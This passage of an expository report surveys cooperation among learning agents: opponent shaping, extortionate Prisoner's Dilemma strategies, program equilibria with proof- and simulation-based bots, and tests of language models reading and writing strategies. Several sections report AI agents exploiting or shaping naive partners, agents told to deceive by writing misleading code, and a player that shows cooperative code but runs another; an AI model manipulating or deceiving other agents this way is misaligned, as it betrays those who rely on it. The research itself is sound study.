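LOLA also looks only one step ahead and needs to know how its partner learns. Later methods remove both limitations by letting the agent play through many of its partner's learning steps and rewarding it for its total score across them. The agent can then accept a loss in one game if what its partner learns from that game raises the agent's reward in later ones. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), from 2022, uses one component to play and another to set the first one's policy between games. Its successor, Shaper, uses a single network whose memory carries over from game to game.

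Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that M-FOS gives too much weight to the payoff from the current game and loses the signal about what the partner is learning. That signal is weak because a naive partner usually updates its policy after a batch of games, so each of the agent's moves has only a small effect on the update. The paper's own learning rule adds up these small effects across the batch.

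Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied the long-horizon approach to Gemma 2, a small language model. The naive partner updated after every 20-round game. The shaper updated only after five such games, and its prompt included a running count of the outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two naive learners ended up defecting against each other, with 1 point each per round. A shaper led its partner into behaviour that it could exploit, in that game and in two other competitive games. In Stag Hunt and a cooperative variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, shaping improved the pair's results.

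All these methods train a slow learner against fast, naive ones, so they don't directly explain why two equally capable learners would cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues offer an explanation, which starts from the idea that the best strategy against a naive learner is to extort it.

### Extortion

An extortionate strategy makes cooperation the partner's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can do this while remembering only the previous round. In their example, which uses the standard payoffs, the agent cooperates with these probabilities:

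- 11/13 after both cooperated
- 1/2 after it cooperated and its partner defected
- 7/26 after it defected and its partner cooperated
- 0 after both defected

If the partner always cooperates, the agent cooperates with probability 11/13 after a round in which it cooperated, and 7/26 after a round in which it defected. In the long run, the agent cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. The partner averages 21/11, or about 1.91, per round, and the agent averages 41/11, or about 3.73. No other strategy earns the partner more. If the partner always defects, the two soon reach mutual defection and stay there, each getting 1 per round.

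Whatever the partner does, the agent's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times the partner's gain. Press and Dyson prove this with determinants, but a short accounting argument gives the same result. For each outcome, the table shows the change in the agent's probability of cooperating alongside how far the payoffs depart from the three-to-one split.

| Agent, partner | Change in the agent's probability of cooperating | Agent's gain minus three times the partner's |
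|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | From 1 to 11/13, or −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Cooperate, defect | From 1 to 1/2, or −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Defect, cooperate | From 0 to 7/26, or +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Defect, defect | From 0 to 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

In every row, the change in probability is 1/26 of the number in the last column. The agent's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever, so these changes average zero over a long game. The last column must then average zero too, so the agent's gain is exactly three times its partner's. This holds even if the partner has a longer memory.

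A naive learner gives in to this. Even if it starts by always defecting, it can raise its own payoff by cooperating a little. Press and Dyson simulated partners that kept making small changes to raise their own payoff against an agent that demanded five times its partner's gain. In every run, the partner reached the highest payoff it could get, about 1.59, while the agent got 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens.

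A partner with a theory of mind can also refuse to cooperate, even though both players then earn less, in the hope that the agent will reduce its demand. This works only if the agent notices the refusal and can change its strategy. People often don't keep refusing when they play a machine. In laboratory games reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer.

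Two agents that both follow the fixed strategy do badly. Each demands three times the other's gain, and both demands can be met only if neither gains anything. According to the mathematics site The Aperiodical, they end up defecting constantly. Mutual extortion can produce cooperation only if the extortioners can also adapt to each other.

### From mutual extortion to cooperation

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, gave their agents that ability without building in any shaping method. Each agent was a small sequence model, a neural network that reads the history of the game and chooses the next move. The agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for defecting on a cooperator and −1 for cooperating with a defector.

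An agent played half its games against another learner. In the other half, its partner followed a fixed policy with five randomly chosen probabilities, like those in Foerster and colleagues' experiment. The agent had to infer from the moves which kind of partner it had.

The researchers trained some agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard form of reinforcement learning, and others with their own method, predictive policy improvement (PPI). In PPI, the model learns to predict the whole course of a game, including its own moves. It simulates the next 15 rounds and shifts towards the moves with better simulated results. Across 10 random seeds, agents trained with either method came to cooperate with each other.

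These agents learn at two speeds. During a game, an agent's parameters stay the same but its behaviour changes as it sees more of its partner's moves. Between games, training changes the parameters. The same agent can therefore be both a fast learner that others shape and a slow learner that shapes others. Weis and colleagues tested, one step at a time, how this leads to cooperation.

They first trained a PPI agent only against fixed partners. It learned to identify its partner's policy during a game and to settle on the best reply to it.

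They then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent still adapted within each game, moving towards whatever earned it the most reward, and the new agent learned to exploit this. It made cooperation just rewarding enough for the frozen agent to cooperate, while keeping more of the reward for itself. It earned only about 0.9 points a round, though, less than the 1 point it would have earned from mutual cooperation. When Weis and colleagues repeated this step with A2C, the extorting agent earned about 1.25 points a round.

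Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Each gave the other a reason to cooperate and adapted to the other's pressure, so both cooperated more as a game went on. Training then reinforced this change until the PPI pair cooperated. The A2C pairs also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

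In the full experiment, the fixed partners kept the agents adaptable, and the other learners exploited that adaptability. Partway through training, agents still tried to extort each other at the start of a game and then cooperated more. They mostly defected on fixed partners that did not reciprocate. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed partners, the learners ended up defecting on each other.

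### Telling agents who they face

The learners also collapsed into mutual defection when Weis and colleagues told them at the start of each game who their partner was. If the partner was fixed, the agent received its complete policy, but if the partner was another learner, the agent received only a row of zeros, which identified it as a learner without indicating what it would do. In this report's terms, the fixed partners were fully transparent and the learners were not transparent at all, so the collapse is not clear evidence that transparency destroys cooperation.

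The label probably let the agent treat fixed partners and other learners as separate problems. It could learn the best reply to each fixed partner's disclosed policy without having to infer that policy during play. Against another learner, it was in much the same position as the agents that never met a fixed partner, which also defected. It had little reason to become adaptable, so other learners could not extort it.

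The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that agents in this setting learned to cooperate only when they had to work out what kind of partner they had. It doesn't show what would happen if the learners could read each other's policies, or whether agents that had already learned to cooperate would stop if they were told who they were playing. Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models could come to cooperate in a similar way, because these models also adapt to their context and train on varied behaviour, but their experiment used only small networks in a single game.

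### Learners that can read each other

In Hutter's experiments, learners have access to each other's policies and play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent either predicts its partner's move and responds to it, or acts without predicting. Its policy sets how often it predicts and how likely it is to cooperate after predicting cooperation, after predicting defection, and when it makes no prediction. Each agent must act without predicting at least one time in a thousand, which keeps the two from predicting each other forever. The same requirement also allows fixed programs to cooperate.

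The agents updated their policies after every one-shot game. Each player got 30 if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 40 and the other got 0. After 1,000 updates, the higher earner in each pair of LOLA learners averaged 29.19 and the lower earner 28.74.

Naive learners defected even though they could read each other just as well. Hutter also started some naive pairs with policies that reciprocated about 95% of the time, but their cooperation broke down after a few hundred updates. If a partner reciprocates almost perfectly, the safest reply is to cooperate unconditionally, because any defection, even a predicted one, may provoke another. But once an agent cooperates unconditionally, its partner can gain by defecting. LOLA learners anticipate this and keep their cooperation conditional. Transparency made reciprocity possible in a one-shot game, but the agents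 learned and kept it only if they accounted for their effect on each other's learning.

They also had to look ahead by a sensible amount. Cooperation was most reliable when an agent assumed its partner's learning steps were about three times their real size. Two agents that both assumed steps 30 times the real size averaged only 23.89. An agent that assumed larger steps than its partner did gained no clear advantage, so developers had little reason to compete by making their agents look further ahead.

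The results were much worse in chicken, where each driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. With naive learners, one always went straight and the other always swerved. Their scores averaged 20, compared with 30 each if both had swerved. Two LOLA learners that assumed steps three times too large averaged about 21, so taking account of each other's learning gained them almost nothing. A learner with this setting could also dominate a partner that assumed steps ten times too large, averaging 39.4 to its partner's 1.

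In chicken, two learners using the approximate LOLA formula with a large assumed step could both end up going straight, because each expected the other to learn to swerve. Similarly, the players in the tandem game each expect the other to lower its number. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents can get what they want from each other by reciprocating, but in chicken each wants the other to give way, and shaping gives them no way to decide who should.

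### Is shaping manipulation?

Acting to influence what someone else learns sounds manipulative, and the evidence partly supports this objection. The language-model shaper exploited its naive partner. Press and Dyson showed that a player can set its partner's average payoff anywhere between 1 and 3, whatever the partner does. By varying that payoff slowly, the player could reward any habit it liked in its partner.

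But tit-for-tat also shapes a partner. It is the special case of Press and Dyson's formula in which the agent demands no more than an equal share. If every attempt to influence a learner is manipulation, then ordinary reciprocity is manipulation too. An agent that never tries to influence its partner is a naive learner and will probably end up in mutual defection. Being shaped can also leave a learner better off. A naive learner averaged −1.54 against LOLA and −1.99 against another naive learner, although mutual cooperation would have given it −1.

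Shaping can also protect the weaker side. Hutter describes a game in which a proposer either splits $10 equally or keeps $8 and offers $2. If the responder refuses an unequal offer, neither player gets anything. A naive responder learns to accept the $2 because it is better than nothing. A LOLA responder that looks far enough ahead can learn to refuse more often, because the proposer does better with equal offers once the responder accepts fewer than five unequal offers in eight. *Outlearning extortioners* similarly argues that "unbending" strategies can lead to fairness and cooperation.

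The objection is therefore much stronger when only one side can shape the other. The shaped partner may know exactly what is happening to its payoffs and still have no better reply than to accept a small share. A language model that keeps training on its interactions with other agents could be in this position if one of those agents has learned how the model updates.

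## Programs that read each other's code

An agent needs many games to shape its partner, because the partner has to learn from its own results how the agent responds. A partner that could read the agent's code could find this out before the first move. Hutter's learners had this kind of access but still needed training before they cooperated. Designers can instead write reciprocity into a fixed program.

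*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyzes a game in which two players each submit a program to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Neither player sees the other's program before submitting, but each program receives the other's code as input and can use it to choose a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, in which the players choose programs instead of moves.

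Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds, each with its last $10,000 to spend. Both funds value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. If both clean their streets, each gets 30,000 units. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000, because it values the other's donation as much as its own. If only one gives to the climate, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the funds cannot rely on repeated play to sustain cooperation because they will have no money left. But if AI systems manage the funds and donors insist on seeing the code, each system can read the other's code before it spends anything.

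### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's solution uses the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His program compares its own text with its partner's. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, both get 3. A player who submits anything else faces a partner that defects, and so gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, even though the players meet only once. Switching to a program that defects also changes the partner's move, because the new program is no longer a copy of the partner's. The usual argument for defection fails here because it holds the partner's move fixed.

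The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. Conitzer and Oesterheld trace the same program to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and to a 1998 book by Ariel Rubinstein.

But an extra space or a renamed variable is enough to make two such programs defect on each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this could easily happen if people in different communities wrote their own versions of the same idea. Each fund's system may also need code for its own causes, which would make the two programs differ. The funds could put both sets of instructions into a single file, but they would first have to agree on every character of it.

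### Proving that the partner cooperates

A more robust program would cooperate with any partner that cooperates with it, however that partner's code is written. It can't just run the partner's program to see whether it cooperates, because if the partner does the same, each will keep running the other and neither will finish.

DupocBot, which Andrew Critch and colleagues described in 2022, searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its partner will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Its name stands for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proof system in full. The system consists of the standard axioms of arithmetic and two symbols for the moves. Every program and every proof has a code number, so a claim about what a program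 does can be written as a claim about numbers.

No partner can exploit DupocBot. The proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, so if DupocBot finds a proof that its partner will cooperate, the partner will. DupocBot defects against a program that always defects, because the claim that this program will cooperate is false and has no proof of any length. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, provided k is large enough for it to find a proof, even though defecting would earn it 5.

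The outcome is harder to predict when two DupocBots play each other, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. One might expect both proof searches to fail. Mutual defection would be consistent with both programs' rules, just as it was for two players following "do the same as my partner".

Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that the searches succeed. Let C be the claim that DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself. By the theorem, a proof system that can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true" can also prove C. The system can prove this conditional from DupocBot's code, because if C has a proof of at most k symbols, the search will find it and DupocBot will cooperate, making C true. It can do so without first establishing that such a proof exists. C therefore has a proof, which both copies find, so both cooperate.

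The theorem itself can look like a trick, but its proof is short. Logicians can construct a sentence L that refers to itself and states "if L has a proof, then C is true". The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Putting this together with L, it can prove C.
2. So if L has a proof, C has a proof too, and by the condition above C is then true.
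3. Step 2 has shown that if L has a proof, then C is true. This is exactly what L states, so the system has now proved L.
4. L therefore has a proof, and C follows.

DupocBot needs a version of the theorem that accounts for proof length, because it cannot use a proof longer than k symbols. Critch derived one in 2019 by assuming that a system can verify its own proofs with an amount of work proportional to their length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their system, in which the work can grow as fast as the sixteenth power of the length, and showed that this bound is enough. Two DupocBots therefore cooperate whenever k is above some threshold, although the theorem does not give the threshold's value.

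Two DupocBots that cooperate with each other are in equilibrium. A player who switches to another program can't get 5, because the other player's DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, and 3 is the next best payoff.

CupodBot sounds friendlier because it cooperates unless it proves that its partner will defect, but by the same reasoning, two CupodBots defect on each other. If "CupodBot defects against a copy of itself" has a short enough proof, each copy will find the proof and defect, which makes the claim true. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. A program's default move can therefore be misleading, because the outcome depends on which claim the program tries to prove.

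Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues answered the question for their proof system with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so DupocBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate.

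### Simulating the partner

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) returned to the simpler idea of running the partner's program and found a way to make the simulation stop. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without simulating anything. The rest of the time, it simulates its partner playing against it and copies the simulated move.

When two of these simulators meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. At each level, the program has probability ε of cooperating without simulating anything. The chance that the chain is still going after n levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The program at the bottom of the chain cooperates and each program above it copies the move it simulated, so two simulators always cooperate with each other.

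This is an equilibrium only if ε is small enough, because a partner can take advantage of the unconditional cooperation. Suppose the partner submits the simulator, and the agent submits a program that defects on it with probability d. The simulator copies a simulated run with probability 1 − ε, so it defects with probability (1 − ε)d. Each run draws its own random numbers, so the two real moves are independent. Weighting the four outcomes of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma by their probabilities gives the agent an average of:

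3 + (3ε − 1)d − (1 − ε)d²

If the agent always cooperates, d is 0 and its payoff is 3. The last term can only lower its payoff, so if 3ε − 1 is zero or negative, no value of d gives it more than 3. If 3ε − 1 is positive, a small enough positive d does. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium exactly when ε is at most 1/3.

The middle term reflects the gains and losses from occasional defection. Each time the agent defects, it gains 2 points, since it gets 5 instead of 3 from a cooperating simulator. But the simulated run is equally likely to produce a defection, and the simulator copies that run with probability 1 − ε. When it copies a defection, the agent is usually cooperating and loses 3 points. The gain of 2 is no larger than the expected loss of 3(1 − ε) when ε is 1/3 or less.

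Checking only a program that always defects would give the wrong limit on ε. That program averages 1 + 4ε, which is below 3 for any ε under 1/2. When ε is 0.4, it averages 2.6, but a program that defects one time in six averages about 3.02, so the simulators would not be in equilibrium.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat. The simulations take the place of earlier rounds, and the probability 1 − ε has the same role as γ, the weight of the next round in a repeated game. With the standard payoffs, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium when γ is at least 2/3, which matches the limit of 1/3 on ε.

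A designer choosing ε has to balance running time against protection from defectors. Lowering ε from 1/3 to 1% cuts what a program that always defects gets against the simulator from 2.33 to 1.04, but it raises the average number of nested simulations from 2 to 99 when the simulator faces a copy of itself.

Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation to proof partly because it responds identically to programs that behave identically. It also requires only running the partner's code, not analyzing it. But with three or more players, the simple version may never finish. With three players, if each program simulates both of the others, each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. That is more than one when ε is below 1/2, so the number of simulations tends to multiply.

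Simulating one of the other programs, chosen at random, avoids this but can make it unclear who is to blame for a defection. Suppose the first player's program simulates the second player's program, and it defects. The second program may be at fault, or it may be punishing the third for defecting in a simulation that the second ran, so the first program can't tell which of them to punish.

In Cooper and colleagues' solution, each program sets at the start how deep its simulations will go. It reads this depth from a list of random numbers that all the programs share, and it gives every program it simulates a shortened list, so the simulated program stops sooner. Each program can then simulate all the others and obtain a complete simulated history of play. Without the shared list, programs of this kind still halt, but simulation-based programs cannot reach some equilibria.

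### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz proved that cooperation is only one of many possible outcomes of a program equilibrium. The players can get any combination of average payoffs that they could produce by choosing their moves independently, provided that each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

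This allows very unequal outcomes. Suppose the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates one time in three. The first averages 1 and the second about 4.33. Both players can submit a program that carries out this arrangement when it meets its own copy and defects against any other program. The first player can't gain by submitting a different program, because the second player's program would then defect and the first would get at most 1. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

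Players therefore have to arrive at the same equilibrium. If each submits a copy-checking program that favours itself, the texts differ and both programs defect. DupocBot and the simulator reduce this problem by cooperating with a wide range of partners, but only if someone submits them.

Duclaux and colleagues examined which equilibria a population would reach if it had eight programs to choose from.

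| Program | Rule | Against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | Cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects | Defects |
| TitForTatBot | Treats its partner as its partner would treat CooperateBot | Cooperates |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what its partner would do to DefectBot | Defects |
| OBot | Cooperates only if its partner would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | Defects |
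| EBot | Defects if its partner would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if its partner would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its partner | Cooperates |
| DupocBot | Defects unless it proves that its partner will cooperate | Cooperates |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it proves that its partner will defect | Defects |

Working out these encounters by hand is slow and easy to get wrong, so the researchers used Lean, a system that checks mathematical proofs by computer. They proved what each proof search would find, because running the searches would take far too long. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean code. Lean checks every step, so readers don't have to trust those agents, but they do have to trust the underlying logic library and the ten definitions the researchers added to it.

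The payoffs were 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Each player could choose programs at random with fixed probabilities. The equilibria fell into three groups. In the first, the players always cooperated and got 2 each. In the second, a single mixture of CooperateBot, OBot and EBot produced mutual cooperation in 11 of every 18 encounters, and each player averaged 1.5. In the third, the players always defected and got 0.

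DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player must choose it with a probability of at least one in nine. It protects cooperators that can be exploited. For example, DefectBot earns 3 from each CooperateBot it meets and nothing from each DupocBot. In a population of two thirds CooperateBots and one third DupocBots, it would average 2, the same as the other programs. If the share of CooperateBots were any higher, DefectBot would start to spread.

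To see which equilibrium would emerge, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs met at random and became more common when they earned more than average. They started 1,000 populations with random shares of the eight programs, and all of them ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in all 1,000, and in 955 of them CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived too.

The results for two of the 36 possible pairings, DupocBot with DBot and DupocBot with EBot, depend on an unproved convention about proof length. DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot would defect on DefectBot. To cooperate in return, DupocBot has to prove that it would defect on DefectBot, which means proving that its own search for a proof about DefectBot would fail. But a proof that no proof of k symbols exists may itself need more than k symbols. Whether it does depends on how briefly the system can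 prove that it contains no contradiction up to a given length, which logicians have not settled.

Duclaux and colleagues assumed that the proof does not fit, so DupocBot defects against both programs while they cooperate with it. They then repeated the analysis with the opposite assumption, under which both pairs cooperate. In this second analysis, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. The choice of assumption makes some difference, but cooperation remains by far the most common result.

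The choice of programs is a bigger limitation. "Equilibrium" here means that no player gains by switching to another of the eight. When the researchers added two programs designed to defect on DupocBot or on CupodBot and cooperate with everyone else, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. Some of the rest spent a very long time close to full defection, because a rare DupocBot among defectors gains only when it meets another DupocBot. DupocBot's average share of the random starting populations was one in eight. Programs like it might take much longer to spread if they started out very rare, as they would if most designers ignored their partners' code.

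### Language models that read and write strategies

A program equilibrium requires programs that read other programs well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public software library. They gave a model the code of one strategy and asked whether that strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. They ran each strategy to find the right answer.

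The researchers removed the comments, which might have described the strategy, and in one version of the test they also replaced the strategies' names. OpenAI's o4-mini then answered correctly 88% of the time. It still scored 84% when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. The models were therefore following the code's logic to a considerable extent. Several models that did not reason by default did much better when asked to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for instance, rose from 40% to 80% on the original code.

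Still, this task is easier than DupocBot's. The question has only two possible answers, and the strategy's partner is a fixed program that doesn't read code, so the test leaves out the circularity that arises when two programs read each other, which Löb's theorem resolves. The models were also less accurate with strategies that, like Oesterheld's simulator, make random choices. The figures are for 2025 models and may understate what newer ones can do.

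Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on the language model Kimi-K2 write the programs. Two agents each wrote a Python program to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the standard payoffs. During a match, each program could read its opponent's current code. After each match, the agents saw the results and each other's code, and rewrote their programs for the next one. Each pair played ten matches, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

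Some agents were told only to maximise their own payoff. Cooperative agents were also told to avoid deception and exploitation, while deceptive agents were told to deceive where it helped, for example by writing misleading code. The deceptive agents gained little and did not outscore their opponents by much. The cooperative agents lost only a few points to the other two kinds. The results were similar in the Coin Game, where each agent can make the other lose points by taking certain coins.

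However, the agents may have cooperated more because the game was repeated than because they could read each other's code. The programs did most of their code-reading in the first match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon settled on short variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to the opponent's moves and ignore its code. The agents still learned from each other's programs between matches, since only about 10% of their later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one. But in a ten-round match, a program can punish defection without reading its opponent's code. A one-shot game would be a better test of whether language models can find the equilibria that Tennenholtz described.

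The experiment also doesn't settle which equilibrium agents will reach. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate populations of the three kinds of agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, the agents that maximised their own payoff took over from any starting mixture. The researchers describe these end points as approximate program equilibria, but they tested only three sets of instructions on one model, so an agent with different instructions might still be able to invade.

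### Can anyone read a neural network like this?

The theory treats an agent as a program whose code determines its behaviour. A language model fits that description, since its parameters and the software that runs them form a program. But a partner can't easily work out the model's behaviour from its code. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, which rules out DupocBot's method in practice.

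Simulation is more promising because a partner can run a network without understanding it. The partner would need the network itself or a faithful copy, the inputs the network would receive in the real game, and enough computing power to run it. At an ε of 1%, two large models simulating each other would need about a hundred runs each on average, so designers would probably choose an ε closer to the limit of 1/3 and accept larger losses to defectors.

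Agents can also replace the proof with a judgement. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters, which read an opponent's code and infer what it is likely to do. This is much more practical than searching for proofs, but it gives up DupocBot's guarantee against exploitation, which depends on a proof system that never proves anything false. An interpreter that is right 88% of the time can be exploited, especially by an opponent that has written its code to mislead it. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research into the internal workings of neural networks will help agents infer one another's behaviour more reliably.

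The Kimi-K2 experiment avoids the problem by making the part of the agent that the opponent must read small. The network writes a short program that plays the game, so the opponent needs to understand only a page or so of Python, not the network. The network can write a different program for the next match, but within a match, the program that the opponent reads must be the one that plays. Tennenholtz could assume this because both players submit their programs to a computer that runs them. Agents that meet without such a computer need some other way to verify it, since a player that shows DupocBot a cooperative program and then runs a different one can defect and get a payoff of 5.

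## How accurately a partner must read an agent before cooperation pays

Most partners judge what an agent will do from a conversation, a few trial runs or knowledge of who built it. Unlike DupocBot, they cannot prove what it will do, and they are sometimes wrong. Whether an agent should be cooperative then depends on how often its partner reads it correctly.

### The accuracy threshold

Suppose the partner cooperates exactly when it predicts that the agent will cooperate, and its prediction is right with probability p whatever the agent is disposed to do. Let T be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. An agent disposed to cooperate averages pR + (1 − p)S. An agent disposed to defect fools its partner with probability 1 − p, so it averages (1 − p)T + pP. The cooperative disposition pays when:

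p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

If the partner reads the agent correctly with probability p, then with the standard payoffs a cooperator averages 3p and a defector averages 5 − 4p. Cooperation therefore does better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. If the partner is right 80% of the time, a cooperator averages 2.4 and a defector 1.8. If it is right 60% of the time, they average 1.8 and 2.6. The threshold is always above one half because T − S, the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs, is always larger than R − P, the gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. For the two charitable funds, whose payoffs were 50,000, 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000, the threshold is 75%.

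A partner may be better at recognising cooperators than defectors, or the reverse. If it recognises a cooperator with probability a and a defector with probability d, then at the standard payoffs an agent does better on average by cooperating when 3a + 4d is above 5. A partner that recognises every cooperator must therefore recognise more than half of the defectors, and one that recognises every defector must recognise more than a third of the cooperators.

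A partner that always predicts cooperation because most agents cooperate may usually be right. It recognises every cooperator but no defectors, so the total is only 3, and an agent that defects gets 5 every time.

*Translucent Players* gives a similar condition for games in which cooperating costs the agent c and gives its partner b. As before, α is the probability that the partner detects a switch and responds to it, and β is the probability that the partner was initially going to cooperate. Cooperation is rational if αβb is greater than c. If b is 3 and c is 1, an agent that is certain its partner will cooperate (β = 1) needs α to be above 1/3, and one that thinks the chance is 1/2 needs α to be above 2/3. With these payoffs, no value of α is high enough if β is 1/3 or less. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium because an agent that expects defection has little to lose if its partner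 detects that it is defecting.

### Why it might pay to be trustworthy

The threshold assumes that the partner cooperates when it predicts cooperation, although a selfish partner would defect and take 5. The philosopher David Gauthier gave a reason for such a partner to cooperate in *Morals by Agreement*. He contrasted straightforward maximizers, who always choose whatever benefits them most, with constrained maximizers, who cooperate with people they take to be constrained maximizers too. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, describes the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to become a constrained maximizer because this disposition brings the highest utility one can get in practice from dealing with others who have it. Second, once someone has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

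Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) refined his argument to include accidental exploitation, which can happen when two constrained maximizers meet and only one recognises the other.

The effect of such mistakes is easy to calculate if all agents read each other independently and with the same accuracy p. With the standard payoffs, a constrained maximizer averages 1 + 3p − p² against another constrained maximizer and p against a straightforward one. A straightforward maximizer averages 5 − 4p against a constrained maximizer and 1 against another straightforward one. The accuracy at which constrained maximizers do better therefore depends on their share of the population.

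| Share of others who are constrained maximizers | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| All | 63% |
| Half | 68% |
| One in ten | 86% |
| One in a hundred | 98% |

The first figure is below 71% because constrained maximizers also misread their partners and sometimes get 5 by defecting on a cooperator they did not recognise.

At an accuracy of 80%, constrained maximization is better than straightforward maximization only if more than about 17% of other people are constrained too. A population of constrained maximizers would then be stable, but so would a population of straightforward ones, and Gauthier's argument gives nobody in the second population a reason to be the first to change. Franssen argues that the case for constrained maximization may hold only for a single person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If the others also choose their dispositions rationally, each person's best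 choice depends on what the rest choose.

The economist Robert Frank made a related argument about emotions. People who feel guilt and sympathy tend to show it in ways that are hard to fake, so others can pick them out as partners, but looking closely takes effort. Suppose a cooperator gets 3 points from dealing with another cooperator but loses 0.6 by checking people until it finds one, which leaves 2.4. If it trusts the first person it meets instead, it gets 3h points on average, where h is the share of cooperators. While h is below 80%, cooperators do better by checking, which leaves cheats to deal with one another for 1 point each. Above 80%, checking isn't worth the effort, so cheats do well again. The population settles at around 80% cooperators, which would explain why honest people and cheats can both persist.

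*Integrity for consequentialists* (Christiano, 2016) turned the idea into a decision rule. A person who judges actions by their consequences should pretend that choosing an action causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who chooses it. If he is tempted to pass on a secret, he should count never having heard it among the consequences, since a friend who knew he would pass it on would not have told him.

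The rule amounts to acting as if p were 1. If p is really 60%, following it loses 0.8 points per encounter in the game above. Christiano gives two reasons to think the real loss is usually small. First, people's expectations of him come from his past behaviour, his reputation, their experience of similar people, their reasoning about him and their attempts to read his character. He argues that all of these give him reasons to act with integrity, and that their influences must add up to 100%. Second, he expects people to draw stronger conclusions from cheating that was hard to catch. If the chance of discovery falls from 50% to 5%, each discovery may count about ten times as much against the cheat, so the expected penalty stays about the same.

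The second reason is plausible, but the first is weaker than it looks. The influences on a partner's expectation can add up to 100% without all depending on what one person does. Someone who trusts a man because most people in his profession keep their promises will still trust him if he alone starts breaking his. Christiano would answer that his own decision is correlated with the decisions of people like him, and he acknowledges that some of his reasons apply only because he rejects causal decision theory. He does not take the rule literally in every case. For example, if he and someone else were trying to think of the same number between 1 and 20, he would not expect to succeed just by choosing 17.

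### After the reading is over

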